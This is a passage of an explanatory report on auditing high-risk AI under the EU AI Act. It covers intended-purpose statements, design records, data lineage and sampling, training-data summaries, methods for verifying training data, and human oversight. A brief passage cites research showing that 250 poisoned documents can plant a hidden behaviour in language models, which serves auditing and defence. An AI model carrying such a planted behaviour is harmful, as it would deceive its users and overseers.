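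Excluding groups of patients makes the statement more precise, but each exclusion also makes it easier to satisfy and the product less useful. The detection rate does not show this loss. If 8 of the seventh hospital's 20 monthly sepsis patients fall into excluded groups, an alert that catches 80% of the remaining 12 will catch fewer than 10, or about half of the hospital's cases. Auditors, and hospitals considering a purchase, should ask what share of all cases the alert will catch.

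### Recording design decisions

A record of design decisions describes how a company arrived at its statement of purpose. Makers of medical devices have long kept such records under rules known as design controls. In 1990 the FDA reported that design faults had caused about 44% of the quality problems that led to voluntary device recalls over six years in the 1980s. It adopted design controls in 1996, and since February 2026 the US rules have relied on ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality management.

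Under design controls, the manufacturer turns users' needs and the intended use into written requirements and designs the device to meet them. Verification checks the design against those requirements, and validation checks whether the device meets the users' needs and the intended use. The sepsis alert could pass verification by calculating every score as specified and still fail validation because its warnings come after the first antibiotic has been given. The manufacturer also reviews the design at planned stages, approves changes before making them, and keeps the results in a file.

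For an AI system, a useful entry in such a file might read as follows:

- Chosen: send each warning to the responsible nurse.
- Rejected: page the on-call doctor; show the warning only on a ward screen.
- Reason: in a two-week trial, nurses reached the patient in a median of 9 minutes and doctors in 41, and staff missed most warnings on the screen.
- Date: 14 March 2027, before work on the messaging software began.
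- Approved by: the head of clinical safety, with the trial report attached.

Annex IV of the AI Act requires the main design choices, the reasons for them and any trade-offs. It does not expressly require the rejected options or the date and approver of each choice, although these details make an entry checkable. The auditor can compare the date with the software's change history, confirm that the trial report existed by then, and ask the head of clinical safety to explain the choice without notes. She should also pick a feature of the finished alert, such as the hourly calculation, and ask for the decision behind it. This will quickly reveal whether the file covers only the decisions that reflect well on the company.

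The rejected options are often the most informative part because they show which risks the company knew about. The company's lawyers would therefore least like a court to read that part after a patient has died. A rule that demands candid records has to overcome this incentive to discuss awkward options by telephone instead of in writing. Even a complete record proves only that someone gave this reason at the time, and the company may in fact have chosen nurses because the messaging contract was cheaper.

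### What a written purpose cannot prove

A company can write or rewrite the purpose after it knows the results. The sepsis company's original claim ended "before staff have begun to treat it". If the company deletes those words after the assessor finds the 12 late alerts, the detection rate returns to 86% and the alert passes. A version history that the company cannot edit would reveal the deletion, as would an earlier copy held by the notified body or a customer. Narrowing a claim after a failed test can be honest, but the company should then test the new claim on new patients.

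Drug regulation has the strictest answer to this problem. The European Medicines Agency expects a company running a late-stage trial to freeze its models and data processing and document them in the statistical analysis plan before anyone unblinds the data. If the company then makes an unplanned change, the agency treats the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a provider testing a high-risk system.

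Some companies have a reason to understate what their product does. A hiring tool can escape the high-risk class if it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision, so the maker of software that ranks applicants may prefer to write that it "organises applications for recruiters". ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, notes that systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, and that human oversight alone does not qualify a system for it. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and an auditor can compare that document with the product. If the first screen sorts 300 applicants by "match score" and usage data show that recruiters rarely open an application below the twentieth, the tool influences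 the decision, even if the document says it does not.

Modest wording helps even less where AI is part of a physical product. ADVANT Nctm explain that a component can count as a safety component because its failure would endanger people, whatever purpose the provider gave it. Lift doors are one of the Commission's examples. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union excluded components used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control, unless their malfunction would endanger health and safety.

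People may also start using a system for purposes that an honest statement did not include. The seventh hospital might switch the alert on in its children's ward, or managers might begin giving intensive care beds to the patients with the highest scores. Patients' ages in the usage data would reveal the first change. To detect the second, an auditor would have to interview staff or compare scores with bed allocations, because managers make those decisions outside the software.

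The legal consequences are less clear. The European Commission notes that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. The sepsis alert is already high-risk, and for such systems the test under the Act is whether someone has substantially modified the system. A hospital that runs the unaltered software on children has clearly departed from the instructions for use, but it is doubtful whether that counts as a modification. Under the US rule, a company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device in another way does not by itself make that an intended use.

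### Marketing claims as evidence

An auditor who wants to know what a company really offers should compare its advertisements, sales slides, demonstration videos and answers to hospital tenders with the technical documentation. Two American cases show what this comparison can reveal.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

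Any buyer should have questioned the figure. If it meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. At ten minutes each, that would take one reviewer roughly 25 years of work. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers what its products are for and disclose their known limitations and misuses.

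In the other case, the purpose a company advertised did not match the one it had built for. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had trained or tuned the tool's model only on academic writing while selling it for text of every kind. The FTC said independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, when guessing would be about 50% accurate. The FTC's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Anyone with both the advertisement and a description of the training data could have seen the problem before running a test.

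Neither case came from a regulator that had reviewed the product before sale. Consumer protection law applied because the companies had made specific claims. A company that advertised only "advanced AI" would have given the authorities much less to challenge, so such enforcement may push some companies towards vaguer advertising. This is one reason to require a precise statement of purpose as well.

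### A ban that does not depend on declared purpose

European legislators decided that a provider's stated purpose should not determine whether certain AI systems are banned. The 2026 amendment added two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

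Article 5(1a) sets out when selling such a system is illegal. The ban applies if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies, whatever the purpose, if two conditions hold together:

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification
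- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report

Suppose a company sells a photo editor that lets shoppers try on clothes, and its file, terms and advertisements mention no other use. If an ordinary user can upload a photograph of a colleague and regularly get a nude image back, the company has to show safeguards that work and cannot use those documents as a defence. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union list examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

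US device law treats a product's design as evidence of what its maker intended. The second test in Article 5(1a) goes further by making the provider's intention irrelevant, so much of the inquiry can be done by experiment. An auditor could test the photo editor with several hundred attempts in varied wording and count the successes, although the Act does not specify how many successes would make the outcome "reproducible". Testing for child abuse material is legally delicate, and the legislators allow for it where national law provides a defence for legitimate evaluation.

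Deployers still break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. The second test would also be hard to extend to most high-risk systems. Legislators could name these images in advance as something no provider may readily supply, but a sepsis warning may save one patient and waste a doctor's time on the next. General-purpose models have no single use, so their developers publish specifications of how a model should behave instead of a statement of purpose.

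The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

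## Tracing the data

The sepsis company states that its alert is for adults on general medical and surgical wards. An auditor needs the data lineage to check whether the 40,000 admissions used to train the model came from such wards. Data lineage is the record of where data came from and every change made to it before it reached the model. Without it, the auditor has to rely on the company's own description of the data.

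### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's current rule on the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. (Validation data are the records a developer uses to choose between versions of a model.) The provider's practices must cover:

- the relevant design choices
- how it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting them
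- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and combining
- assumptions about what the data measure
- whether enough suitable data are available
- biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination, and the measures against them
- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to deal with them

The data must be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The European Commission's non-binding summary above the article omits that qualification, which makes a demanding duty sound impossible to meet. If a system involves no training, the rules apply only to the data used to test it.

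Where relevant, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires datasheets that describe the data sets and their provenance in general terms and explain how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code*, a proposal for automating compliance checks, that a general description gives much less detail than documentation for each record. A company could meet this requirement and still be unable to trace a single admission record to the hospital it came from.

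The draft standard on data, prEN 18284, should add detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* lists representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness among the qualities the standard will measure. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the working group's convenor, outlined a version with chapters on raw data, annotation, release, maintenance and retirement. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is published, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Companies can use that series for now, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

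### Sensitive data used to detect bias

To learn whether the alert misses sepsis more often in one ethnic group, the company has to know patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids the processing of such data unless an exception applies. The new Article 4a, with which the European Parliament and Council of the European Union replaced Article 10(5), permits it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The provider must meet six conditions:

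- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access
- no other party receives or accesses the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
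- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, and to other AI systems and models, for the kinds of bias listed in Article 10. The seventh hospital could therefore check for bias in its own patients' data, though the extension does not require it to. The permission covers only work on bias, and health data are sensitive in the same legal sense, so the company needs a separate exception to train on the 40,000 admissions.

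Two of the conditions can hinder auditing. Once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the bias test, and the ban on access by other parties could, if read literally, exclude an examiner the company hires. The company should at least keep the test code and the totals for each group.

There is unlikely to be a standard method for deciding when the permission applies. Davenport said the committee was not standardising the old version, partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement and partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

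### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends this to every stage of training, including later fine-tuning. California's AB 2013 has required something similar for generative AI since 1 January 2026.

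| | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, if they released or substantially modified it since 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; for scraped data, the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content (less for small firms) | The sources or owners of the datasets |
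| Amount | One of three very broad ranges for each type of content | The number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Copyright | Measures to respect limits on text and data mining | Whether the datasets include protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Personal data | Minimal information about data from the provider's own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
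| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

Neither document traces individual items of data from their source into the model. A photographer can learn from the EU summary that a company scraped the site where she posts her work, but not whether it used a particular picture to train the model. The European Commission states that the AI Office will not check training data work by work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about domains missing from the summary's list.

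To protect trade secrets, the template also requires less detail about licensed data and leaves out the exact mix of sources. The developer xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could learn a good deal from a full list of sources and their proportions, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the list from a regulator bound to keep it confidential.

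### Data integrity in medicines regulation

Medicines regulators expect more of each record. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing says data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). A reader should be able to tell who recorded a value and that they did so at the time. The company must keep the first recording or a true copy. US rules on electronic records also require that changes not obscure earlier entries.

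The emphasis on timing comes from experience with cases such as Ranbaxy's. In 2013, the drug maker's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges and admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which measure how well a drug keeps over time. It had run some of the tests weeks or months later than it reported. The results might have been accurate, but they can't reliably show how long a drug keeps if the test dates are wrong.

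Under these rules, each label in the sepsis data would have to include the name of the doctor who assigned it, the time and the notes she relied on. If a colleague later changed a label from "yes" to "no", both entries would remain. Article 10 requires practices for labelling but does not prescribe these details. They matter because a team that relabels difficult cases after seeing the model's mistakes can raise its measured accuracy without improving the model.

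At an EU workshop on AI in medicines, officials told companies to show that their data have not been "synthetically generated or completely made up", according to Pink Sheet's *AI Complexity Not A ‘Free Pass’ To Dodge Regulatory Standards, EMA Warns*. The ALCOA rules help because anyone who invents a patient must also invent a doctor and a time of entry, which can be checked against staff rotas and other records. But a person who promptly enters a false value under her own name still satisfies most of the rules.

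### Building a lineage record

Suppose the six hospitals exported 47,200 adult admissions, from which the company made its training set of 40,000. Its lineage record might look like this:

| Step | Admissions left | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the exports | 47,200 | Hospital, dates covered, the query that selected the patients, legal basis, hash of each file |
| Remove duplicates | 45,300 | The matching rule and the 1,900 entries it removed |
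| Remove admissions with no blood results | 42,200 | The reason, and a list of the 3,100 admissions |
| Remove patients already on sepsis treatment when they reached the ward | 40,000 | The definition of treatment, and a list of the 2,200 admissions |
| Label each admission | 40,000 | The definition of sepsis, who applied it and when, and any changes |
| Train the model | 40,000 | Hash of the final dataset, code version, settings, hash of the model file |

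Each source needs its own entry for legal basis. The hospitals collected these data to treat patients, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. One hospital's agreement may permit "research" without mentioning products. There are only six agreements, so the auditor can read them all.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing one blood result produces a completely different string. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the company records the hash when an export arrives, an auditor can recalculate it two years later and see whether the file has changed.

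A company that controls both the file and the list of hashes could replace both, so it should give a copy of each hash to an outside party, such as the notified body or a time-stamping service. Even then, a hash can only show whether the file has changed since it was hashed, not whether the patients recorded in it are real.

For every transformation, the company should keep the code as well as a description. The auditor can then run the code on the six exports and check that it produces the same 40,000 admissions. If doctors did the labelling by reading notes, she can't rerun it, but she can give a sample of the notes to two other doctors and see how often they agree with the recorded labels.

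The last row of the table connects the data to the product. Without it, the company could keep perfect records of one dataset and sell a model trained on another. The hospital can calculate the hash of the model file it received and compare it with the hash in the record.

If a patient successfully demands the erasure of her data, the company can't keep the old version of the dataset. It has to make a new version with a new hash, and nobody can then rebuild the old one exactly. The company can still record the date, the number of admissions it removed and the reason.

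Systems that look up documents while they run also need a record of those documents. Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot whose error rate rises from 4% to 9% after its operator rebuilds the collection of documents it consults. The model has not changed, so a record of its training data would not explain the increase. They propose hashing the collection and comparing it with the version from the last assessment. For a model bought from a supplier, they propose that the buyer check that the supplier's public summary exists and document only the layers of data the buyer controls.

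*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed what is now an established format for documenting datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it.

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), records the history of data as entities, activities and agents, in a form that software can search. In the sepsis example, the file of 45,300 admissions is an entity, the removal of duplicates is the activity that generated it, and the engineer who ran the code is the agent. An auditor who finds an error in one hospital's export can then search the records for every dataset and model derived from that export. A datasheet would not give her that list, but PROV has no standard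 way to warn that the data are unsuitable for children.

### The auditor's test

Buscemi and colleagues classify lineage tracking and dataset versioning as controls, which an assessor can mark as met by confirming that the records exist. An auditor learns more by tracing randomly chosen admissions back to their sources.

She picks the records herself from the company's register of 40,000 and decides in advance what counts as a failure. For each one, she asks the hospital for the original record and checks that the patient was an adult on a general ward, that the vital signs and blood results match, and that the notes support the label. The company probably holds only coded identities, so the hospital must use its key to find each patient. If the hospital has destroyed the key, no record can pass.

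How many should she check? If a proportion *p* of the register is faulty, the chance that *n* random records contain no fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To exclude a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence, she needs that chance to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, the answer is 58.4, so she needs 59 records. For 1%, it is 298.1, so she needs 299. If all 299 trace correctly, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 400 of the 40,000 admissions are faulty. Tracing them takes about 75 hours at 15 minutes each. The size of the register hardly affects the number of records she needs, so 299 would also be enough for four million admissions.

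The formula holds only if she finds no failures. With one failure among the 299 records, she can exclude only rates above about 1.6%, or about 630 admissions. Correcting the faulty record and then reporting 1% would be wrong. To allow for one failure and still report 1%, she would have had to plan a sample of 473 records.

A random sample can also include too few of the records that matter most. If 2% of the admissions were sepsis cases, as at the seventh hospital, the register has 800 of them but her sample has only about six. She should draw a separate sample of at least 59 sepsis cases, because the alert learned what to look for from those labels. One hospital may have kept worse records than the others. Taking 59 admissions from each of the six, 354 in all, would let her rule out a 5% failure rate at each hospital.

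However well she designs this sample, it can't reveal admissions that the company left out of the register, because they can't be selected. Suppose the hospitals' own lists for the period contain 47,700 eligible admissions, and an engineer silently dropped 500 that the model handled poorly before anyone counted the exports. She could still trace all 40,000 remaining admissions perfectly.

To find such omissions, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, taking admissions from lists the hospitals keep for their own purposes, such as billing, and looking for each one in the register or among the recorded exclusions. A sample of 299 admissions has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing 500. Comparing the totals, 47,700 and 47,200, would reveal the gap sooner. Neither method works for a source the company never declared, such as a file it bought from a data broker,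 because the auditor has no list to start from.

### How poor the records are in practice

Few public datasets would do well in such a test. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning back to their origins. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did list were wrong. A developer who copied the licence from the download page could easily have recorded the wrong one.

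In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the group found that errors build up between the original source and the finished dataset. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones had non-commercial restrictions, so checking only the datasets' own licences would have missed most of these restrictions.

Companies that build large models disclose little about their data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 developers an average of 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. IBM scored 95, so fuller disclosure is technically possible. The index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well by fully describing bad data.

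The EU's public summaries were slow to appear. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five documents to assess by January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each against up to 242 questions. The Swiss Apertus models did best, scoring 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the required summary. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about public training data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

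These scores measure how well a provider completed the template. Bria AI, which declared only licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness although it disclosed relatively little, because the template requires little information about licensed data. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not have noticed a source that a provider left out.

By August 2026, more summaries were available. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of them mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. It also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's undated *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* now covers 64 summaries. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

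The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Checking a model against its declared data

An auditor may be able to detect an undeclared source from the model itself, even though the register doesn't list it. If the model is as small as the sepsis alert, she can ask the company to retrain it in front of her with the declared data and the same code, settings and random numbers, which might take minutes. If the new file matches the product exactly, and the training started from scratch, the company is unlikely to have used undeclared data.

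This is rarely possible with large models, because retraining costs too much and tiny rounding differences between runs prevent an exact match. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a cheaper check called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the data in training order, the code, and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns a few short stretches of training and compares the results with the saved copies, allowing for rounding.

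She also uses the fact that a model does slightly better on data it has just seen. If a saved copy of the model shows no such improvement on the batch that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably did not use that batch. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that set the order of the data, which makes it harder to fake a training history afterwards.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested their methods on language models of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and caught a wide range of known attacks. But the verifier needs access to the data and the model, and can miss a small amount of added data. This is a serious gap if someone wants to plant a hidden behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models of up to 13 billion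 parameters.

Outsiders who have only the model often use membership inference, which looks for signs, such as unusual confidence, that the model was trained on a particular record. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this method can't prove a model was trained on a given text. A convincing proof needs a known false-positive rate, meaning how often the test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the text. Measuring this rate would require training the same model without the text, which an outsider can't do.

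Researchers usually substitute other texts that the model can't have been trained on, perhaps because they are newer. But older texts may score as more familiar simply because their language resembles the rest of the training data, so the test may be detecting age.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random text before publication so that training on it can be detected later. A publisher could write 1,000 random versions of a sentence, publish one chosen at random and keep the others secret. A model that hadn't trained on the published version would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most familiar, so that ranking would be evidence of training. The method doesn't work for texts already online. Word-for-word reproduction of a long passage is also good evidence that a model trained on it, but a model may have trained on a passage without reproducing it.

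With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, which works much like a hash, and then proves that training on that dataset produced the model. The time needed to generate the proof is still a problem. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, though checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Haochen Sun and colleagues had reported under a second per step for a simpler network of the same size, but large language models have billions of parameters.

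Secure hardware adds far less overhead. A protected area of a processor runs the training and uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement listing the hashes of the code, the dataset and the finished model. On Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2024 benchmark found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. A 2025 study of training across four of the chips measured a much larger slowdown, eightfold on average, mostly from encrypting the traffic between them. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell chips to reduce that slowdown.

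The verifier then has to trust the chip, which sits in the building of the company under examination. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors and forge such statements.

Even an unbroken proof or attestation covers only the link between a dataset and a model. The mathematics would still be correct if the company had invented the patients or used their records unlawfully, so the auditor has to trace the records back to the hospitals.

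### Traceable data can still be unsuitable

A well-known American case involved data that were probably quite accurate. Hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because less money had been spent on Black patients' care. They calculated that correcting this would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

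An auditor could have traced every dollar to a genuine bill. The mistake was assuming that cost was a measure of need, so Article 10's item on assumptions may matter more than its item on origin. If an assumption is written down, a doctor or statistician can at least dispute it.

The sepsis company's lineage record shows a similar problem. The company removed 3,100 admissions with no blood results, about 7% of those left after it deleted duplicates. If a fifth of the seventh hospital's patients have no recent blood results, the alert was not trained on any patients like them. The company followed its procedure and recorded the exclusion correctly, but somebody still has to compare the exclusion with the patients on the wards where nurses will use the alert, and then test the alert on patients like those left out.

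## Showing that human oversight works

The sepsis alert will miss some patients however good its data is, and the company relies on nurses to notice them. At a detection rate of 80%, the seventh hospital can expect about four missed cases a month, along with 98 false alarms that nurses must recognise as false. A company can run experiments to measure how often nurses catch these errors, much as it tests its software, but most of the evidence organisations offer is documents.

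### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duty. A company must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The company can build these measures into the software, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

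- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

An auditor can check the last two in an afternoon by asking a nurse to dismiss a warning and a manager to switch the alert off. The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. A company could arguably satisfy the wording with a notice on the login screen.

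Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight of the alert to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The hospital remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no maximum number of patients or warnings per nurse. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union relaxed the general duty on AI literacy in 2026 but left the duty to assign competent overseers unchanged.

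Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

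Suppose two people check each facial recognition match, and each wrongly confirms 30% of the false ones. If they judge independently, only 9% of false matches get past both. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, 30% get through, the same as with one checker. The real figure is probably in between, since the same lookalike can fool two careful people. An auditor should find out whether the second checker could see the first one's answer and how often the two disagree, because a pair who have agreed on 5,000 matches in a row are probably not judging independently.

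If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a test of human involvement, while the first of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply for another year. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

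An organisation could try to escape this rule by having an employee approve every output, so data protection authorities ask whether the employee's involvement is meaningful. Ben Green's paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes their tests. The Article 29 Working Party, a former group of European data protection authorities, said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely.

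SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under the AI Act, an assessor asks whether the provider designed the system for oversight and whether the deployer chose suitable people, while under the GDPR the question is what someone did in a particular case. For example, recruiters might receive 300 applications ranked by software and rarely open one below the twentieth. Their employer may have trained them well and given them full authority to change the ranking, which would do much to satisfy Article 26. But it is hard to see any meaningful human involvement in the decision on the applicant in 250th place, whose file nobody opened.

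### Evidence of design and evidence of operation

IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart is fairly weak evidence of how oversight was designed. Each usual kind of evidence has a counterpart that shows what happened in practice.

| Subject | What shows the design | What shows the operation |
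|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Written instructions for responding to a warning | A sample of real warnings, with what staff did after each |
| Training | The syllabus and the attendance list | Staff results on practice cases that include errors by the system |
| Authority to stop | A written delegation and a working off switch | Past occasions when someone used it, how long it took, and how managers reacted |
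| Staffing | The planned number of cases per reviewer | Rotas, actual caseloads and time spent on each case |
| Review records | The form that reviewers complete | Completed forms with reasons, and records of which documents the reviewer opened |

The entry on authority usually gets too little attention. A nurse may be formally allowed to ignore the alert but still expect trouble if she does and the patient dies. An auditor will often learn more by asking three night-shift nurses what happened to the last colleague who overruled the software than by reading the delegation letter.

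Three of Buscemi and colleagues' seven methods for checking human oversight deal with consent, user preferences and opting out. These methods protect a user's choices but have little to do with catching a system's mistakes.

### How well people catch a system's errors

Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand meaningful human input. He concluded that all of them assume people can provide effective oversight, an assumption few policymakers had examined. In his view, the evidence mostly suggests that people cannot, and the policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

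The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the assumption in a large experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). First, 528 members of the public did a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well.

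About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, stopped favouring them with the fair model, and discriminated against them with the generic model. The fair model did not remove their bias over nationality.

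Yet even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Evidently, advice can shift a group's decisions even when its members often reject it. The payment scheme may have contributed to the shift, because most participants would have earned more by following either model, including the discriminatory one. A real job is not so different. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

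In a University of Washington experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials. With biased advice, participants chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, though equal credentials gave people less reason to disagree with the advice.

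#### Studies of clinicians

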